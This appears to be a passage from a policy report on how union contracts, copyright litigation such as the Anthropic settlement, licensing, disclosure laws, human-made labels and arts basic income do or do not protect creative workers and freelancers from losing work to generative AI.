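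McClatchy's tool works from an article written by a person, so by a simple test it would not count as replacing a reporter. But the company may later need fewer people because it can turn one article into five. A contract that covers only stories written entirely by AI would not address those job losses.

### Does regulating replacement prevent it?

Critics can fairly object that most of these terms regulate replacement but don't prevent it. An employer that follows the rules can usually still replace the worker by using a synthetic voice instead of a replica, waiting out a notice period, or paying severance from the first few weeks' savings. Even the actors' strongest new rule has an undefined exception. Only the staffing minimum clearly requires a studio to hire people.

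The unions can reasonably reply that a rule can make replacing workers with AI unprofitable without banning it. According to TheWrap, no union could negotiate an outright ban on AI. A union that insisted on one might have ended up with no rules at all. Crabtree-Ireland says the new contract's small and medium-sized improvements together make a real difference, and expects synthetic performers to remain the exception.

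Unions can also improve weak terms over time. The 2023 contracts gave writers their first rule on staffing during production and gave actors consent rights with several gaps. The 2026 contracts extended the staffing rule and closed some of those gaps. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that discussing real cases as they arise could help produce more concrete rules in the next contract.

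It will be hard to tell how well the terms work. If studios rarely use synthetic performers over the next few years, the rules may have deterred them, or they may not have wanted to use synthetic performers anyway. Falling employment wouldn't show that the terms had failed, since most of Hollywood's recent job losses seem to have had causes other than AI. A better test would compare similar roles in union and non-union productions, although producers who want to use AI may avoid union contracts, which would skew the comparison.

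The comparison would also have to account for work that moves abroad or to non-union companies. The writers' staffing rule doesn't apply if any of the production takes place outside the United States and Canada, so a studio can avoid it by filming elsewhere. If strong terms mainly cause work to move, they protect the people who still have union jobs but reduce the number of those jobs.

Unions' power to win stronger terms in 2030 depends partly on how much studios still need their members then. A strike puts pressure on a studio by stopping production. An actors' strike would barely slow the producers of China's AI micro dramas. Hollywood films are much harder to make with AI, and studios still rely on stars to sell tickets. But if synthetic performers become good enough for supporting roles, a strike by the actors who usually play those roles will cost a studio much less.

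## What protects freelancers who have no union contract?

Most freelance illustrators, copywriters and translators can't win the terms that union contracts provide. No employer has to bargain with them, and American competition law generally forbids them to set prices together. They can still turn to copyright lawsuits, disclosure laws, human-made labels and contract clauses, and Ireland pays some artists a basic income. The lawsuits have produced the most money so far, but that money compensates for books AI companies have already copied and gives clients almost no reason to hire an illustrator for the next job.

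### Why freelancers can't bargain like film workers

Screenwriters and film actors move from job to job like freelancers, but studios usually hire them as employees for each production. American law lets employees bargain together over pay and exempts that bargaining from competition law. An illustrator who draws for 15 clients is an independent contractor, legally a small business. If 200 illustrators agreed never to charge less than $400 for a picture, the law would generally treat the agreement as price fixing, as it would if rival petrol stations agreed on the price of fuel.

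The Supreme Court took this approach in 1990, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*. About 100 lawyers in Washington, DC who defended poor people at public expense had refused new cases until the city raised their fees to $35 an hour. The court ruled that this was illegal price-fixing.

The law isn't completely settled on whether freelancers can jointly refuse work over pay. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Boston sided with Puerto Rican jockeys who had refused to race because of their pay. Although they were independent contractors, the dispute was about payment for their labour. Freelancers could try the same argument, but courts in most of the country don't have to follow that ruling, and an illustrator who licenses a finished picture is arguably selling a product rather than labour.

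The European Commission's guidelines of September 2022 are more permissive. They let people who work alone bargain collectively if they earn at least half their work income from one client, work side by side with a client's employees, or work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also said it would not act against freelancers who bargain with a company that has at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover. Translators in Lyon could therefore jointly negotiate post-editing rates with a large agency, though the guidelines don't oblige it to take part. The guidelines don't apply in Britain, where competition law also bans price-fixing between sole traders.

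Bargaining over price alone could give clients more reason to use AI. The firm in the advertising example was $55 better off using AI when the illustrator charged $400. If illustrators jointly raised the price to $450, the firm would be $105 better off using AI. To keep the work, illustrators would have to negotiate over when a client may use AI, as the unions did.

### What the Anthropic settlement pays for

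The largest payment to writers so far comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over more than seven million books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training an AI model on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

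A book qualifies only if it has an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Just 482,460 works made the list. The first payments were $2,203.56 per work, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, and the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website describes the first instalment as about 70% of the total. That gives roughly these amounts:

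| Work | Total payment to the writer |
|---|---|
| Self-published novel on the list | $3,150 |
| Novel on the list from a traditional publisher, with the default half share | $1,575 |
| Novel never registered with the US Copyright Office | Nothing |
| Product descriptions, a translated manual or an "About Us" page | Nothing |

The settlement therefore does not cover most freelancers who have lost commissioned work. It also pays only once, while an illustrator can lose thousands of pounds a year in commissions.

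Writers who accept the settlement money give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but keep any claims about its models' output and about its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). But the company says those files were never in the training data of any model it has released commercially, so destroying them does not affect Claude, and firms can keep using it in place of copywriters.

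Even a payment this large would barely affect a client's choice. ChatGPT users made more than 700 million pictures in the first week or so after OpenAI added a new image generator in March 2025. If a company that sells AI pictures had to pay $1.5 billion and passed the whole cost on to customers, spreading it over that many pictures would add about $2.14 to each. The firm in the advertising example would return to the illustrator only if each picture cost $55 more, which would mean spreading the payment over fewer than about 27 million pictures.

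### Can a flood of AI work count as harm?

When American courts decide whether copying is fair use, they consider its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Many creators want courts to count market dilution as part of that market effect. For example, an AI model trained on romance novels might produce thousands of new ones that copy no sentences from the originals but together draw readers away from the original authors.

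In June 2025, two judges in the same California court disagreed about whether competition from non-infringing AI output counts as harm when deciding fair use. According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use*, the judge in the Anthropic case decided that it does not. Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard a case against Meta, decided that it does. The writers suing Meta still lost because they had presented no real evidence of market dilution. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes Chhabria's prediction that in similar cases "the plaintiffs will often win" if they have better evidence about the market.

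Researchers have since produced some of that evidence, including the stock image study and the studies of ebooks. The next major test is the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, where news publishers and authors are suing over AI training. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that outside groups have filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss market dilution. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the company's models improved.

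Kang writes for the Authors Alliance, which filed a brief against the theory and calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes that the author of *Bridgerton* can't stop others from publishing romance novels, and thinks the same should hold when they use AI. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) also argues that competition is not infringement. The critics' strongest point is that a court can't easily confine the rule to AI. As the Authors Alliance put it, "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it", so a search engine or a parodist might one day face the same claim.

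But the critics' *Bridgerton* example leaves out the copying. An AI company copies whole books to build its product, which a rival novelist who borrows a few books from a library doesn't do. The disagreement is over whether a court should count harm from competing books that the copying made possible, even if none of those books contains copied text.

The only American appeals court to rule on AI training so far sided with the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026 it upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Ross had copied 2,243 of the summaries. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court thought the summaries' purpose had hardly changed, because both products helped lawyers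 find relevant law. Ross could have written its training questions from free court opinions but found the summaries easier to use.

Ross's tool didn't generate text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this limit. The court's reasoning could still help some freelancers. If a games studio trained an image model on one illustrator's pictures so that it could stop commissioning that illustrator, this would be much closer to what Ross did than training a general chatbot is. But the illustrator would need to have kept the copyright, and many studios insist on owning the art they commission.

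### Why a courtroom win might not save the next commission

Even if creators win on market dilution, the theory fits commissioned work badly because it concerns the market for works that an AI company copied. A stock photographer whose old pictures stop selling has lost that market. But an illustrator whose client generates this year's Christmas card has mainly lost a commission for a new picture, which the AI company could not have copied because it did not exist yet.

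Winning a copyright suit also may not take the AI model off the market. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that a company that loses on fair use will often have to pay for a licence rather than stop using the work. Copyright doesn't protect style either, so a client can usually ask an AI model for a picture in a freelancer's style without owing the freelancer anything.

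One freelance artist has already found it difficult to sue a client over AI output. The artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to turn copyrighted art into covers for novels by Sandra Brown. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed the claims for now because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to the original art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Such claims become harder to make as models get better at making something new out of what they have learned.

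European law gives freelancers a little more control over training, but no right to future work. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in German song lyrics that its models had memorised, a ruling OpenAI could appeal. The same month, the High Court in London largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its main claim over training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. In March 2026 the British government said it no longer favoured its plan to allow training unless owners opted out, which left the existing law in place.

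### Licences mostly pay the owners of large catalogues

In a brief supporting the creators in the OpenAI litigation, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that AI companies can buy permission in a healthy licensing market. The deals it cites include *The New York Times* with Amazon, Getty Images with Perplexity, Universal Music with Stability AI, and Princeton University Press with the licensing firm Cashmere. Each seller controls thousands of works. But an AI company has little reason to negotiate with a copywriter over 60 blog posts, and the copywriter has often signed the copyright over to the client.

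Some AI licensing deals share the money with writers. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors $2,500 each to let an AI company train on a book for three years, and authors could refuse. The payment is useful income from a book that has stopped selling, but the deal doesn't require anyone to commission another book.

Licensing may make replacement easier. A client who avoids image generators for fear of a lawsuit has less reason to worry about one trained entirely on licensed pictures. In the advertising example, the licence adds a few cents to the cost of the picture but removes some of the expected cost of mistakes. The agency that sold the licence is paid, but an illustrator who never had a picture in its catalogue loses the client and receives nothing.

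### Disclosure laws could change a client's mind

A compulsory label could do far more than a training licence to change the client's choice. In the advertising example, the generated picture was worth $700 to the firm. If a label cut that value by 8%, or $56, the firm would be better off hiring the illustrator. The 31.5% fall in clicks found in the advertising experiment would be far more than enough to change the firm's choice, unless the generated picture was about as good as the illustrator's.

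Disclosure laws leave out most of the work freelancers do. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on synthetic performers in December 2025, and it took effect in June 2026. It requires anyone who makes an advert to disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, and none of this money goes to performers. The law exempts audio adverts, and adverts for films and games if the film or game uses the synthetic performer in the same way.

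That might persuade a shop to photograph a human model, which could also bring work to a photographer. It doesn't help an illustrator who draws kettles or a copywriter who describes them. The fine is also small compared with the cost of filming an advert with actors, so a firm that cares only about money might risk it. A large brand has more to fear from the publicity.

The EU's AI Act is broader, and its disclosure duties were due to apply from August 2026. Firms must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A cartoon fox does not meet that definition. Firms must disclose AI-generated text only if it is published to inform people about matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A retailer can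 therefore publish 400 generated product descriptions without a label. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Britain has no general law of this kind.

### Human-made labels and contract clauses

Creators who can't make others label AI work can still label their own as human-made. The Authors Guild has offered a Human Authored mark since January 2025. Authors who use it promise that a person wrote the book, apart from minor uses of AI such as checking spelling. The guild doesn't pay them to use the mark, so they benefit only if readers value it.

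Readers who dislike AI writing may pay for work certified as human-written, particularly if they already follow the author. Most commissioned work has no such readers. Visitors to a plumber's website won't look for a certificate on the "About Us" page, so the plumber won't pay extra for one. A mark that relies on writers' promises also loses value if people cheat, and detectors can't reliably catch them.

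Contract clauses are more direct, because the client has to agree to them before getting the work. In 2023 the Authors Guild published model clauses for book contracts. One forbids the publisher from using the book to train generative AI without permission. Others require the author's consent before the publisher uses an AI translator, narrator or cover artist. A human translator may still use AI as a tool, as long as the translator controls and approves the result.

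These clauses can protect people who never sign them. If a bestselling novelist insists on a human cover artist, an illustrator whom the publisher might otherwise have replaced gets the commission. Of the existing measures, this is the closest to the unions' staffing rule, because the publisher can't generate the cover however much money it would save. How many people the clauses protect depends on how many authors have enough bargaining power to insist on them, and on whether those authors will use that power to protect somebody else's job rather than to get a bigger advance.

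Freelancers have much less success when they write their own AI clauses. A copywriter can forbid a client to train a model on 60 finished blog posts, which would stop the client from building a cheap imitation of the copywriter, but the client can still order the next post from ChatGPT. A client who dislikes the clause can also hire someone who doesn't ask for it, and freelancers who jointly insist on it might face the same competition laws that restrict joint pricing.

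### Paying artists whatever their clients do

Public money can support artists without changing anything about AI. Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts began as a trial in 2022, when the government chose 2,000 artists at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and paid them €325 a week. An evaluation for the government valued the benefits at €1.39 for every euro of public money, though most of that was the estimated value of the artists' improved wellbeing. A longer-term scheme followed in 2026, with 2,000 places at €325 a week for three years.

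The payment is €16,900 a year, more than five times what a self-published author will get for a book in the Anthropic settlement. An illustrator who receives it could afford to charge the firm in the advertising example $330 instead of $400 and win the job back from AI. But the trial's recipients spent more time on their art and less on other paid work, so many would probably turn down a dull advert. Turning it down may be good for them and for Irish art, but the firm would still use AI to make the advert.

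The scheme also selects people because they are artists, not because they have lost work to AI, so someone who translated washing-machine manuals for 20 years is unlikely to qualify. Its 2,000 places are too few to replace the income of a whole profession, and paying ten times as many people would cost about €338 million a year.

### The case against restricting AI

A rule strict enough to protect the illustrator's commission may also stop people from getting pictures they could never have commissioned. If a law banned the generated picture in the earlier blog post example, the firm would have no picture and the illustrator would still have no job. The same applies to a café that wants a drawing on its menu, and to the three people who made *The Inverse Zone* without a film crew because they couldn't afford one.

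A modest fee on each generated picture would do less harm than a ban. At $60, the firm in the advertising example would return to the illustrator, while the firm with the blog post would still gain $105, down from $165. At $200, the blog post would go without a picture. But the right fee depends on what each picture is worth to its buyer, which no government can observe.

Enforcement is harder still. One employee at a small firm may use an image generator on a laptop without any other company knowing, whereas a film studio has a union watching it and a few hundred people who know how it made the film. Anyone can download some image models, so even a court order against an AI company can't remove every copy. Clients could also order the work from a supplier in another country without asking how the supplier made it.

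Checking freelancers' work for signs of AI would harm some who hadn't used it. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing, a copywriter who writes 200 pieces a year without AI can expect two false accusations, and a nervous client may not ask for an explanation. Many freelancers now use AI, and a rule that penalised all AI-assisted work would take commissions away from them too. A rule that exempted AI-assisted work would have to define how much of the work a person must do. Otherwise, a client could avoid the rule by paying someone $20 to change a few lines of a generated drawing.
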